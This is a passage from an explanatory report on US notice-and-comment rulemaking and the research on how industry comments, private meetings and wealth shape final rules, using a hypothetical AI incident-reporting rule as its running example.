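# How Industry Comment Periods Reshape the Content of AI Safety Rules

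## How a comment period works and what the agency owes commenters

Before most binding regulations take effect in the United States, the agency responsible publishes a draft, invites the public to comment in writing, and then issues a final text with an explanation of its choices. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. US states and the European Union have their own versions. The companies a rule would bind usually comment, and the final requirements often differ from those in the draft.

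In a hypothetical case, an agency proposes that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must report within 72 hours any event in which a model causes, or could have caused, more than $1 million in damage. Over two months, developers, trade associations, academics and several thousand private citizens submit comments. A year later, the final rule drops the near misses and allows fifteen days to report. The requirement is clearly weaker, but the reason is harder to establish. The developers asked for the changes, but perhaps the agency's own engineers had doubts, or the White House objected. Strictly, a comment has influence only if it leads to a change that would not have happened without it, and nobody observes that directly. Observers can learn who contributed to the text, at what stage, and what the agency risked by ignoring a given comment.

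### From statute to lawsuit

An agency can make only rules that Congress has authorised by statute. A separate statute, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, sets the procedure. Section 553 of the APA requires the agency to publish a notice that states its legal authority and gives either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. The notice opens a docket, the public file that will hold the proposal, the comments and the final text.

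Next, the agency opens the comment period. Section 553 doesn't set its length. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days and take most comments through Regulations.gov, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Staff then read the comments, decide what to change and draft replies.

The White House also reviews significant drafts, usually once before the proposal appears and again before the final rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, conducts these reviews under a 1993 executive order. An action is "significant" if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or, among other tests, if it raises novel legal or policy issues, which a federal rule on frontier AI almost certainly would. Regulators that Congress set up as independent, such as the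 Federal Trade Commission, were outside this review until President Trump included them in 2025. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), issued by OIRA's acting head, gave them until 21 April 2025 to comply.

Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* explains that OIRA has 90 days to review a rule, with a possible 30 more, and that its most common verdict is "consistent with change", meaning that it approves the rule's intent after altering the content. This makes it harder to trace a change back to a comment, because the change may have come from OIRA, and outsiders often cannot see OIRA's reasoning. Clark told agencies to route all discussions with other departments about a draft through OIRA, and recommended marking them as deliberative.

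The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it is a "major" rule, meaning one with a large economic effect. Congress can still reject it by joint resolution. Lawsuits follow, and a court that finds a defect in the procedure or the reasoning can strike the rule down or suspend it.

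Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period. Congress exempted rules on grants, contracts and foreign affairs, among others, along with any rule for which the agency finds "good cause" to think that comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency that needs to act quickly often issues an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, and takes comments afterwards. The GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, covers 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them as interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal, many in response to COVID-19.

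The practice seems to have grown since. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That figure includes small rules as well as major ones, so it is not directly comparable with the GAO's. Courts have sometimes ruled against agencies for skipping these steps. In 2026, a federal district court threw out parts of a rule on immigration appeals because the exemptions did not apply, and the government has appealed. But a rule issued this way binds people while a court challenge is pending, and comments in the docket cannot have shaped its first version.

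### Answers and reasons

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires "consideration of the relevant matter presented", but it does not explicitly require agencies to respond to comments. Courts developed that duty, and for decades they treated an unanswered serious objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described answering significant comments as a duty under the Act itself. The Court did so almost in passing, as Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, and lower courts have relied on the remark ever since.

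Courts expect agencies to answer significant comments. Under the common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure or purely speculative, and points buried in a long advocacy document. The line is blurry enough that courts can disagree about the same comment. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered a New York conservancy group's comment on a tax rule about land donations. The Eleventh Circuit thought the Treasury had dismissed it too quickly, while the Sixth Circuit thought it was too general to need a reply.

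An agency may reject every comment it receives if it explains why. The explanation must be sound, because courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency failed to connect the facts to its choice or overlooked an important part of the problem.

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement of an ozone plan against its challengers while their case continued, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given no reasoned response to a concern raised in comments. The EPA had proposed a single plan for 23 states. It chose pollution controls by finding the level of spending beyond which spending more would do little to improve air quality downwind, and it assumed that all 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that this level might shift if some states dropped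 out. The EPA added a clause to keep the plan running in the remaining states, but did not address whether the same controls would still make sense there. Litigation then removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

Justice Barrett, dissenting, found only one comment in the record that raised the objection, and she thought it was ambiguous. *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, by the law firm Sidley, recommends challenging the agency's factual assumptions during the comment period, because a poor answer from the agency can bring down the entire rule.

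All this assumes that officials think about a comment when they write an answer to it. Aida worries in *Ticking the Boxes* that this will stop being true once agencies have language models draft the replies. An official could prompt a model to rebut every critical comment and get a response document that looks thorough, without anyone at the agency having read even the best comments in full.

### How far the final text may move

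Courts also limit how much a final rule can differ from the proposal. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which means that people with a stake in it should have anticipated the change and had a fair chance to comment. This limit keeps an agency from proposing one thing and adopting another, but if it were too strict, the agency could not revise a rule in response to comments without starting the process again.

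The size of a change between the proposed and final rule matters less than whether the agency warned commenters that it might make one. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) collects cases on both sides. In the 1970s the federal workplace-safety regulator proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and then adopted 50. An appeals court allowed it because the regulator had asked in its proposal whether 100 left an adequate margin of safety. A dissenting judge called this "a plain absurdity", since nobody had submitted evidence on whether industry could afford 50. In 2013 the same court threw out an EPA change from "will be required" to "is required". The phrase was part of a test for when engine makers could pay a penalty for missing an emissions standard, and the EPA had given no hint in its proposal that the test was open for revision.

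An agency can usually weaken a proposed safety rule in response to comments more easily than it can add new requirements. When railroads complained in 1994 that a regulator had adopted only part of its proposal, the court answered that anyone could have foreseen partial adoption, or no rule at all. But when a pipeline regulator extended a shut-off valve requirement to a class of pipelines that its proposal had not analysed, the court rejected the extension. So if a developer asks an agency to drop or trim an incident-reporting clause, the agency can usually do so without another comment period, provided it gives reasons. A safety group might ask for outside audits that the proposal never mentioned, but to require them the agency would have to hold a second comment period or risk losing in court.

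The pattern has exceptions. In 1985 chocolate manufacturers won a court ruling that the Agriculture Department could not remove flavoured milk from a list of approved foods at commenters' request, because the proposal had not indicated that flavoured milk was in question. An agency can also give itself more room to change the final rule by including questions and alternatives in the proposal, as the lead case shows. Anyone who wants a stricter final rule therefore has good reason to persuade the agency to include the right question before it publishes the proposal.

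### Why a technical comment outweighs an opinion

Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, considers comments like "Protect us from thieving bankers" worthless to officials. Even if such a comment is heartfelt and ten thousand people agree with it, it gives the agency nothing to answer, and no judge will overturn a rule because the agency failed to engage with it. But if a developer writes that the statute covers only actual harm, and that the agency's cost estimate assumes 20 incidents a year when the developer estimates 4,000 from its own logs, the agency has to check the number, defend its reading of the law in writing, and expect to see both points again in a legal brief. It may decide that changing the clause is easier.

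Pierce argues that agencies yield to well-supported objections for this reason, and that they try to settle the main questions before publishing anything because late changes are legally risky. A researcher Pierce quotes thinks a rule "must be essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage". This pushes much of the bargaining into private meetings before the comment period opens.

Under these doctrines, the agency owes a data-rich comment the same reply whether it comes from a firm or a university laboratory. But such comments are expensive to prepare, and firms usually have more reason to pay for them. Pierce imagines a rule worth $3 billion to 300 million people, or ten dollars each, that would cost ten firms $100 million apiece. Each firm can sensibly spend millions on lawyers and consultants, while hardly any citizen has enough at stake to justify spending an afternoon on a comment.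 Firms can also always sue over a rule that costs them money, whereas courts often hold that the people a rule would protect have no standing to challenge its absence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one possible result information capture, in which well-funded groups gain control of a rule by supplying more technical and legal material than the agency or anyone else can match. Most empirical studies find that firms have the advantage in winning changes to rules.

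The quality of a comment seems to matter even when the commenter has political power. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed from 2010 to 2022. The Commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to committee chairs or majority-party members than to other members. Kinnard measured response by citations in the final rule, which are evidence of attention but only weak evidence of influence.

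### Consultations that are not federal rulemakings

Much AI policy goes through other channels, where commenters have less leverage over the agency. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted 694 federal comment periods that closed in October 2026. Agencies published only 139 proposed rules that month and 142 the month before, so most comment periods presumably concern other kinds of documents.

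A request for information, like a notice of inquiry or an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, usually comes before the agency has done much research of its own, according to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*. It normally contains no draft clause to compare with the final one, and the agency does not have to respond to comments. A comment at this stage may still have a large effect on the proposal, but that effect will be nearly impossible to prove.

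Guidance tells companies how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers. It does not bind them the way a rule does, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. The APA exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from notice and comment. When agencies do take comments on draft guidance, they usually do so under their own policies or some other instruction. White House review, however, covers guidance under the definitions Clark set out.

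State agencies follow their own procedure acts, and OIRA has no part in the process. Some states require more of their agencies than Congress does of federal ones. In California, an agency must respond to every objection or recommendation directed at its proposal. If it revises the text, it must normally publish the changes for at least 15 more days of comment. Researchers can use these intermediate drafts to trace how a requirement changed.

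The European Commission consults mostly under guidelines that it wrote for itself. It usually publishes the submissions and a summary of them. The EU treaties oblige it to state reasons for legal acts, but it has no general duty to answer individual comments. A company cannot ordinarily have an act annulled because the Commission ignored its submission, so commenters have to rely on persuasion and politics. Some of the texts on which the Commission consults, such as codes of practice, are voluntary.

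### The ways a requirement can change

Whatever the procedure, the thing to compare is the provision, meaning a single requirement, permission or prohibition. Here is the invented clause again, now with a start date:

*From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer must report to the agency, within 72 hours, any event in which its model causes or could have caused more than $1 million in damage.*

| Change | New wording | What the developer escapes |
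|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | The whole duty |
| Narrower definition | "any event in which its model causes more than $1 million in damage" | Reporting near misses |
| Higher threshold | "more than $50 million in damage" | Reporting all but the largest events |
| Later date | "From 1 January 2030" | Two years of reports |
| Softer verb | "should report" | Any penalty for silence |
| Exemption | "This does not apply to models in internal use only" | Reporting on models it has not released |

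The longer deadline in the opening example, fifteen days instead of 72 hours, is a different kind of delay. The agency still gets the report, but perhaps too late to act on it. Several of these changes are easy to miss. A definition may be thirty pages away from the clause that depends on it. Replacing "must" with "should" changes only one word, but it lets a company that would rather not report skip reporting, just as deleting the requirement would.

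This complicates any attempt to count changes. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should count individual commands instead of comparing whole documents. Each command consists of an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may not", and an action. This unit is surely better than the whole rule, but a tally of commands doesn't show who got them removed. It can also miss a weakening altogether. If the threshold in the invented clause rose from $1 million to $50 million, the actor, verb and action would stay the same, but most of the reports would disappear.

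## Whose comments change US federal rules

For almost three decades, political scientists have studied which commenters get federal rules changed, and they still disagree about how large an advantage businesses have. Almost all of their evidence comes from rules on subjects other than AI, such as pollution, transport and workplaces.

### Business commenters and everyone else

In an early study, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Golden read the comments on eleven rules from three federal agencies. Businesses were the most active commenters on many of the rules, but Golden did not find that agencies systematically favoured them when revising the text. A moderate bias could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample.

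Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and reached the opposite conclusion. In studies of this kind, coders typically record who sent each comment and whether the sender wants more or less regulation than the agency proposed. They then compare the proposal with the final rule to see which way the agency moved. If rules loosen when businesses ask for less regulation, but don't tighten when unions or charities ask for more, businesses appear to have influence that the other groups lack.

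Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Officials may find a united industry hard to resist, especially when nobody else has commented. But the rules that draw comments almost entirely from businesses may also be narrow technical ones, where the businesses' complaints are more often correct. These findings treat businesses as a single group, although some have far more to spend than others. Carpenter and colleagues have since found that wealth brings an advantage in financial rulemaking.

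Commenters seldom get results by making open threats. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators for different kinds of information and threats. Most of the comments were purely informational, and few contained threats to involve the courts or Congress, according to Fan and Yao's summary in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). A company's lawyers may see no need to threaten a lawsuit that the agency's lawyers already know is possible. The finding also fits a more innocent explanation, that firms tell officials things the officials didn't know.

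### Before the comment period and after it

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) followed the complete set of EPA rules limiting industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants, from early development until after the final rule. They coded each docket's index to see who had engaged with the agency and at what stage, and coded the significant changes the EPA made to each proposal.

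Industry dominated the comment period, and it dominated the time before the proposal even more, when public interest groups hardly took part. The earlier imbalance matters because the EPA was still deciding what to propose, and the APA does not require agencies to give everyone equal access at that stage. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they traced participation more fully than influence. Their counts show that industry participated much more often than public interest groups, but they don't measure what industry gained by it.

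Wagner's theory of information capture explains how a lopsided record could distort a rule even if every official is honest and hard-working. There is no penalty for filing too much, and a firm that may want to sue later has good reason to put every argument it can think of into the docket. The issues then split into smaller and more technical ones, until the rulemaking becomes "practically inaccessible to less resourceful groups". A safety charity with two policy staff could probably write a good comment on a 40-page AI incident-reporting rule, but it would struggle to answer 3,000 pages of engineering detail from developers about what counts as an incident.

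Lobbyists can also try to change a rule during White House review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied. Lobbying by businesses alone was associated with change, while lobbying by public interest groups alone was not. Businesses may choose to lobby on rules that reviewers already dislike, so the lobbying may not have caused the changes. When a company both files a comment and lobbies the White House, readers can't tell from the docket alone which effort worked.

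### What agencies concede, and to whom

Agencies make concessions fairly often. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined 12 rules from seven agencies, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, and divided the comments into 708 issues. The agencies made changes on 42% of the issues. They agreed with 54% of requests to clarify wording and 38% of requests for a substantive change.

Agencies gave their longest replies to comments on legal grounds but agreed with them least often, only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for economic arguments. The long replies make sense as preparation for court, since an agency can hardly concede that it lacks authority for a rule without giving up the rule. This suggests that agencies don't yield to every objection that could cause them trouble in court. They may yield on the facts behind a requirement while defending their power to impose it.

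Shapiro found no advantage for commenters who wanted looser rules. Agencies rejected 59% of requests for less stringent regulation and 65% of requests for more stringent regulation, a gap Shapiro treats as no real difference. Whether one commenter or several raised an issue also made no difference to the outcome. Shapiro's findings appear to contradict Yackee and Yackee's.

The contradiction mostly disappears when the number of requests from each side is taken into account. Suppose commenters on an AI rule make 100 requests to loosen it and 20 to tighten it. At Shapiro's rates, the agency would grant 41 of the requests to loosen the rule and 7 of those to tighten it. It would grant about the same share of each side's requests but still produce a much weaker rule. An industry that files most of the requests can therefore weaken a rule even if the agency is unbiased. The two studies also cover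 different kinds of rules. Shapiro chose expensive, prominent ones, which politicians and journalists were probably watching.

Researchers more easily confuse agreement with change when they rely on the agency's own account. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) separated acknowledgement from influence by checking agencies' citations to comments against changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the citations came with no responsive change to the text. Agencies often cite comments they then reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

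Counting citations would therefore exaggerate the influence of wealthy commenters. Agencies have more reason to write out a rebuttal to a trade association that can afford to sue than to a retired engineer who can't. The remaining third of citations can't all be counted as influence either, because an agency may cite a comment in support of a change it had already decided to make.

### Forty-two million comments

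*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) contains by far the largest collection of evidence, with 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. It draws on 16 government sources because some agencies run their own comment systems outside Regulations.gov.

Spangher and colleagues' findings on influence cover only roughly 8.3 million of the comments in the headline figure, those from Regulations.gov with text that a computer could analyse. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) alone received 30.6 million comments, and the researchers have not yet run their full matching process on comments from the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a few others. Their sample is still thousands of times larger than what Yackee and Yackee could read.

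The researchers first grouped near-identical comments so that a mass comment campaign would count once. One language model then divided the rules into provisions, and another divided the comments into claims, which are self-contained statements of one point each. A civil liberties group's comment on a Homeland Security privacy exemption, for instance, became five claims. The two models produced about 676,000 provisions and 13.6 million claims, far too many to compare pair by pair.

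A text-similarity search found the claims most likely to address each provision, and a small trained model scored them. For claims that scored above a low cut-off, a larger language model made the final decision. It was instructed to judge whether the claim addressed the provision, regardless of whether the commenter supported or opposed it. Without that instruction, the model tended to discard claims from opponents and agreed with a set of known answers only 67% of the time, compared with 96% when the instruction was included.

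Spangher and colleagues tested the process on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, in which the agency had cited individual comments by number. They recovered 88% of the links between comments and responses that an earlier researcher had found. The matching looks less reliable elsewhere, because the small scoring model did very badly in tests at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration. However, the researchers had no more than 25 confirmed matches at each agency to test it on.

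To measure how often comments shaped the text of rules, the study sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a claim from a comment with a related provision that the agency had modified or added, and used a language model to classify them. In 10.8% of the pairs with modified provisions, the provision contained wording from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 11.8%, the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Across the whole sample, 35% of the pairs only shared a topic, and in another 35% the agency went against the comment.

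These odds don't apply to a typical comment, because the sample leaves out every provision the agency kept or deleted and every comment that matched nothing. But the model may have missed some borrowing. A human checker who couldn't see the model's labels confirmed 80% of the direct uptake cases, but also found borrowed language in most of the cases the model had labelled as something else. Uptake did track the agencies' stated positions. Agencies took up wording from comments they said they accepted 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% for comments they said they disagreed with.

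Even the best examples of agencies adopting commenters' suggestions are ambiguous. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter, citing technical limits and cost, wanted airlines to notify passengers only when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to say whether the wheelchair has been loaded, including whether it was too large or heavy to fit. The rule includes the commenter's point about wheelchairs that aren't loaded, but airlines must still send the notice that the commenter hoped to avoid.

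In another case, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed to restrict a block of airspace on weekdays. A commenter argued that a temporary restriction would be better, because the area would be used fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule created the restricted area and limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter was apparently repeating someone else's estimate. If that estimate came from the government, the agency may have taken the number from its own files rather than from the comment.

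Different groups of commenters also raise different concerns. Spangher and colleagues assigned each claim a single main concern. The table shows their count of comments from each group and the group's two most common named concerns.

| Group | Comments | Most common concern | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.7 million | Environment, 34.8% | Public health, 20.2% |
| Advocacy groups | 287,000 | Environment, 43.9% | Public health, 10.5% |
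| Industry | 164,000 | Costs and jobs, 63.0% | Science and methods, 14.7% |
| Labour unions | 5,500 | Safety, 38.9% | Costs and jobs, 30.4% |
| Law firms | 4,000 | Legal authority, 67.4% | Costs and jobs, 12.8% |

The union figures vary widely between agencies. Individuals spread their claims across many subjects, and only 0.2% of those claims were mainly scientific or technical. The groups differ partly because they comment on different rules, but Spangher and colleagues also found substantial differences between groups within the same docket.

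Industry comments concentrate on costs, which White House reviewers weigh, and law firms' comments concentrate on legal authority, which courts review. Spangher and colleagues go too far in taking this pattern as confirmation of Wagner's theory of information capture. Information capture means control over the rule, and a commenter can argue in the agency's terms without having that control. The agencies Shapiro studied rejected most economic arguments and nearly all legal ones. Testing the theory would require uptake rates for each group, but Spangher and colleagues report uptake only for commenters as a whole.

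Spangher and colleagues have better evidence for rejecting the idea that comment periods attract only slogans, because they classify nearly a tenth of individuals' comments as technical. Their overall figure of about 30% is harder to interpret. Individuals sent more than 90% of the comments, so the overall share could not exceed about 17% even if every other comment were technical. The 30% must describe some other pool, perhaps one that gives the smaller groups more weight. They also used the dataset to test whether language models could reproduce what people say about proposed rules.

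### How many provisions survive

Researchers have to establish how much a rule changed before they can credit anyone with the change, and their estimates vary widely. Leahey reports that 32% of proposed obligations survive into the final rule. Spangher and colleagues put the survival rate for provisions at 57%. One could calculate a figure above 98% from Fan and Yao's study of the EPA.

| Study | Rules compared | Test for survival | Proposed provisions lost |
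|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs of proposed and final rules | Similar wording and structure | 68% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets | A language model finds a counterpart | 43% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings | Text similarity above a low threshold | Under 2% |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the test used to decide whether a provision survived. Suppose a proposal reads "a developer must report an incident within 72 hours" and the final rule reads "incident reports are due from developers within 72 hours". Leahey's method matches provisions by actor, verb and action, so it could count the original as lost and the replacement as new. A language model comparing meanings would probably pair the two. Leahey acknowledges that a provision can fail the test while its substance survives.

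Spangher and colleagues also made choices that pushed their results in the opposite direction, towards counting provisions as modified rather than removed. They told the model to choose "modified" whenever it was unsure which had happened. A stronger model then reviewed the results and merged almost 2,000 pairs that the first pass had recorded as a removal and an unrelated addition. Their 57% includes modified provisions, and only 49% of provisions survived essentially unchanged.

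The average survival rate also depends on the mix of agencies. In Leahey's data, about 57% of proposed obligations survived at the Treasury and only 19% at the Interior Department, so a sample with more tax rules and fewer land rules would have a higher average, even with the same test. Using "one third" or "57%" as the base rate for an AI safety rule would be misleading without saying which kind of survival the figure measures.

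Leahey's finding on verbs is probably more useful. Only about 0.6% of the obligations that survived changed between mandatory and permissive language. AI developers who expect "must" to become "may" are therefore unlikely to see that change, at least in provisions that keep most of their original wording. Deletions and changes to the surrounding conditions are much more common.

Small edits to a rule can change what it requires of companies. Fan and Yao used text similarity to separate editorial changes from substantive ones, then checked 116 heavily discussed provisions by hand to see whether a regulated company would have to behave differently under the final wording. The software had labelled 58 of the changes as editorial, but the human review put only 15 provisions in that group.

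### Did the comment cause the change?

Fan and Yao's main results cast doubt on the idea that comments cause most changes to proposed rules. They matched 70,075 comments to 12,243 proposed provisions in the 29 EPA rulemakings. Commenters addressed only 684 of the provisions, or 5.6%, while the EPA revised more than half. Even if the EPA revised all 684, almost nine in ten of the provisions it revised drew no comment in the sample.

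The EPA revised 69% of the provisions that five or more commenters discussed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But a change of president, for example, may cause a controversial rule both to attract many comments and to be heavily revised. Fan and Yao therefore compared provisions within the same rulemaking, which holds the agency, the statute and much of the politics constant. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed provisions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

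They also found that opposition did not predict revision any better than support. The EPA revised 62.3% of the provisions that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter. Some provisions had both, which blurs the comparison, but officials evidently did more than tally the comments for and against.

The "nine in ten" figure is best treated as a warning that rules change for many reasons besides comments. It is not a good measure of how little comments do, because much of the comment text is missing from the data. Nearly 57% of the comments that the EPA received over the study period consisted only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered text from a sample of just 1,634 attachments. Companies and trade associations often submit their detailed arguments as PDFs, so some provisions that seem to have changed without any comment may have been the subject of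 a long industry letter that the researchers never processed.

Even when a provision changes exactly as a commenter asked, the comment may not have caused the change. In the invented AI rule whose reporting deadline went from 72 hours to fifteen days, the agency's staff may have wanted fifteen days all along and proposed 72 hours to leave room for a concession. A researcher would then record a victory for the developers, although the agency had planned the final deadline. Shapiro calls this over-proposing, and Wagner and colleagues consider whether the EPA issued an especially strict early proposal because it anticipated industry pressure.

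Courts usually let agencies loosen a proposal without starting again, which makes this kind of padding fairly easy. The agency still has to justify the stricter version in public, and White House reviewers may object to its cost before it is published. Some padding seems likely, but none of these studies can show how much.

Early lobbying produces the opposite error. If developers privately persuade officials to leave outside audits out of the draft, neither the proposal nor the final rule will include them. A study that compares the two texts would find no change and therefore no influence, even though the developers had won more than a longer deadline. The imbalance that Wagner and colleagues found before the EPA's proposals suggests that such studies could miss a lot of influence.

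Agencies can also run the rulemaking process in ways that discourage scrutiny. Rachel Potter, whose research features in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies facing pressure from interest groups strategically propose complicated rules and keep the rulemaking short. A docket with few comments and few changes could then mean that the agency avoided a fight, though a reader might mistake it for general approval.

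A final rule can match the text of a company's comment even if the comment didn't change the rule. An official and the company's lawyers might agree on a definition in a meeting, and the company might then put that wording in its comment so that the docket contains support for it. A computer comparing the texts would detect uptake, but the company influenced the rule through the meeting, and the comment only documented the result. Alternatively, the company and the agency might both have copied the definition from a technical standard, in which case the company may have had no influence at all.

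The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* similarly explains that its results measure how closely commenters' positions align with the text of securities rules, not whether their letters caused the outcome. An agency that consistently sides with one group might have good reasons of its own for doing so.

Studies of comments probably overstate the effect of comments on rules and understate industry's overall influence. They credit comments with some changes that came from the agency, the White House or a private meeting, and they miss requirements that companies kept out of the proposal. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has measured all of these channels for the same set of rules, but industry's greater access to agencies before the proposal is hard to dismiss.

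### Coalitions as a partial answer to wealth

Poorer groups may have more influence if they form coalitions with groups unlike themselves. Maraam Dwidar used text analysis to study coalitions that comment on federal rules, and found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions that represent organisationally diverse constituencies.

Officials have sensible reasons to listen to such a coalition. If a consumer group, an insurers' association and a university laboratory all support the same definition of an AI incident, the agency learns that people with different interests can accept it. The members can also divide the work. The laboratory might supply the technical evidence while the insurers estimate the cost, so no single group has to match a large developer's budget.

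The advantage over wealth is only partial, because money often pays for the organising. Devin Judge-Lord points out in a dissertation (*Chapter 5 Conclusion*) that a small set of large organisations often mobilises groups with less capacity for lobbying. Judge-Lord also finds that the same large advocacy organisations mobilise almost all public participation, and argues that researchers should usually study whole coalitions instead of individual commenters. A letter with twenty signatures may reflect twenty independent judgements or the organising of one well-funded group. Companies can recruit allies too. A large AI developer that wants a narrower reporting rule could bring in start-ups, hospitals and universities that use its models, and the coalition would look very diverse.

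## Financial rules after 2010: wealth, private meetings and share prices

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which authorised new rules in more than 300 places and left much of their content to financial regulators. The regulators needed to know how trading desks worked and what compliance would cost, and the banks they were about to regulate held most of that information. Several agencies published logs of their private meetings, though the APA doesn't require them to. Researchers have used these logs, along with comment letters, company accounts and share prices, to measure lobbying in finance more closely than in most other fields.

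### What wealth buys

Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, gathered all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies proposed under the Act up to July 2018. They matched 52,672 of these to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, which let them compare, for example, a rich bank with a poorer one. They measured wealth by market capitalisation (the total value of a company's shares) for listed companies, and mainly by assets for banks, credit unions and non-profits.

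In every category, richer organisations were more likely to comment. The non-profits that commented held $98 million on average, against $9 million for those that didn't. About 12% of commercial banks commented at least once, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. The link with wealth was weaker among listed companies, where a company's predicted chance of commenting only doubled, from about 7% to about 14%, as its value rose from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

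Carpenter and colleagues measured influence by text uptake, the number of words in phrases of ten words or more that appeared in both the comment and the final document but not in the proposal. Richer banks and listed companies scored higher than poorer ones. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and those with many volunteers did no better than those with few.

The effect of wealth on the text looks modest. In an analysis of listed companies, each extra $1 billion of market value was associated with about seven more technical terms in a comment, and every ten technical terms with about one more word that matched the final document. By that route, a company worth $100 billion more than a rival would get roughly 70 more of its words into the final document, or about one short paragraph, which can be enough for an exemption.

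Comment quality seems to explain most of richer companies' advantage. Carpenter and colleagues tested four ways wealth might help companies succeed: campaign donations, reported lobbying spending, technical language and legal citations. Technical language accounted for nearly all of the advantage, while donations and reported lobbying accounted for little. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in a comment, while smaller ones used about 100.

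If this is right, paying for experts to help poorer groups would do more to make the comment period equal than limiting campaign donations would. But the measure of quality is crude. A long letter contains more technical terms than a short one and also more phrases that could match the final document, so the scores for sophistication and uptake could rise together even if officials gave no weight to expertise. One bank scored highly for legal language with a four-page comment and 112 pages of attachments, 105 of which were a copy of the proposed rule. Carpenter and colleagues excluded the copied text when measuring uptake, but not when measuring sophistication.

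The weak result for lobbying spending should also be interpreted with care. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) explains that exceptions in the disclosure law let many of the most powerful advocates describe their work as lawyering. A bank that sends its law firm to see a regulator may therefore report no lobbying.

### Meetings before the proposal

Companies that can meet with regulators don't have to wait for the comment period. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied what companies gained from meeting officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while staff were still drafting rules. The Fed had told all its staff to track their meetings on Dodd-Frank rules. Libgober found that publicly traded companies attended 614 meetings before a proposal came out and sent 736 comments afterwards.

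Libgober used share prices to see who gained. Suppose investors expect a rule to cost a bank $1 billion, but the published version will cost it only $600 million. The bank's total share value should rise by about $400 million when the news arrives. That rise reflects the difference between the actual rule and the one investors expected. It doesn't show whether the bank is better off than it would be with no rule, or whether the rule is good for anyone else.

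Libgober found the exact release time of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones, then followed share prices minute by minute for three hours. Because some shares always move more than others, Libgober scaled each movement by the share's normal volatility. Libgober then compared lobbying companies with all their inactive competitors, and also with their closest matches in market value, political spending, lawyers in senior positions and coverage by analysts.

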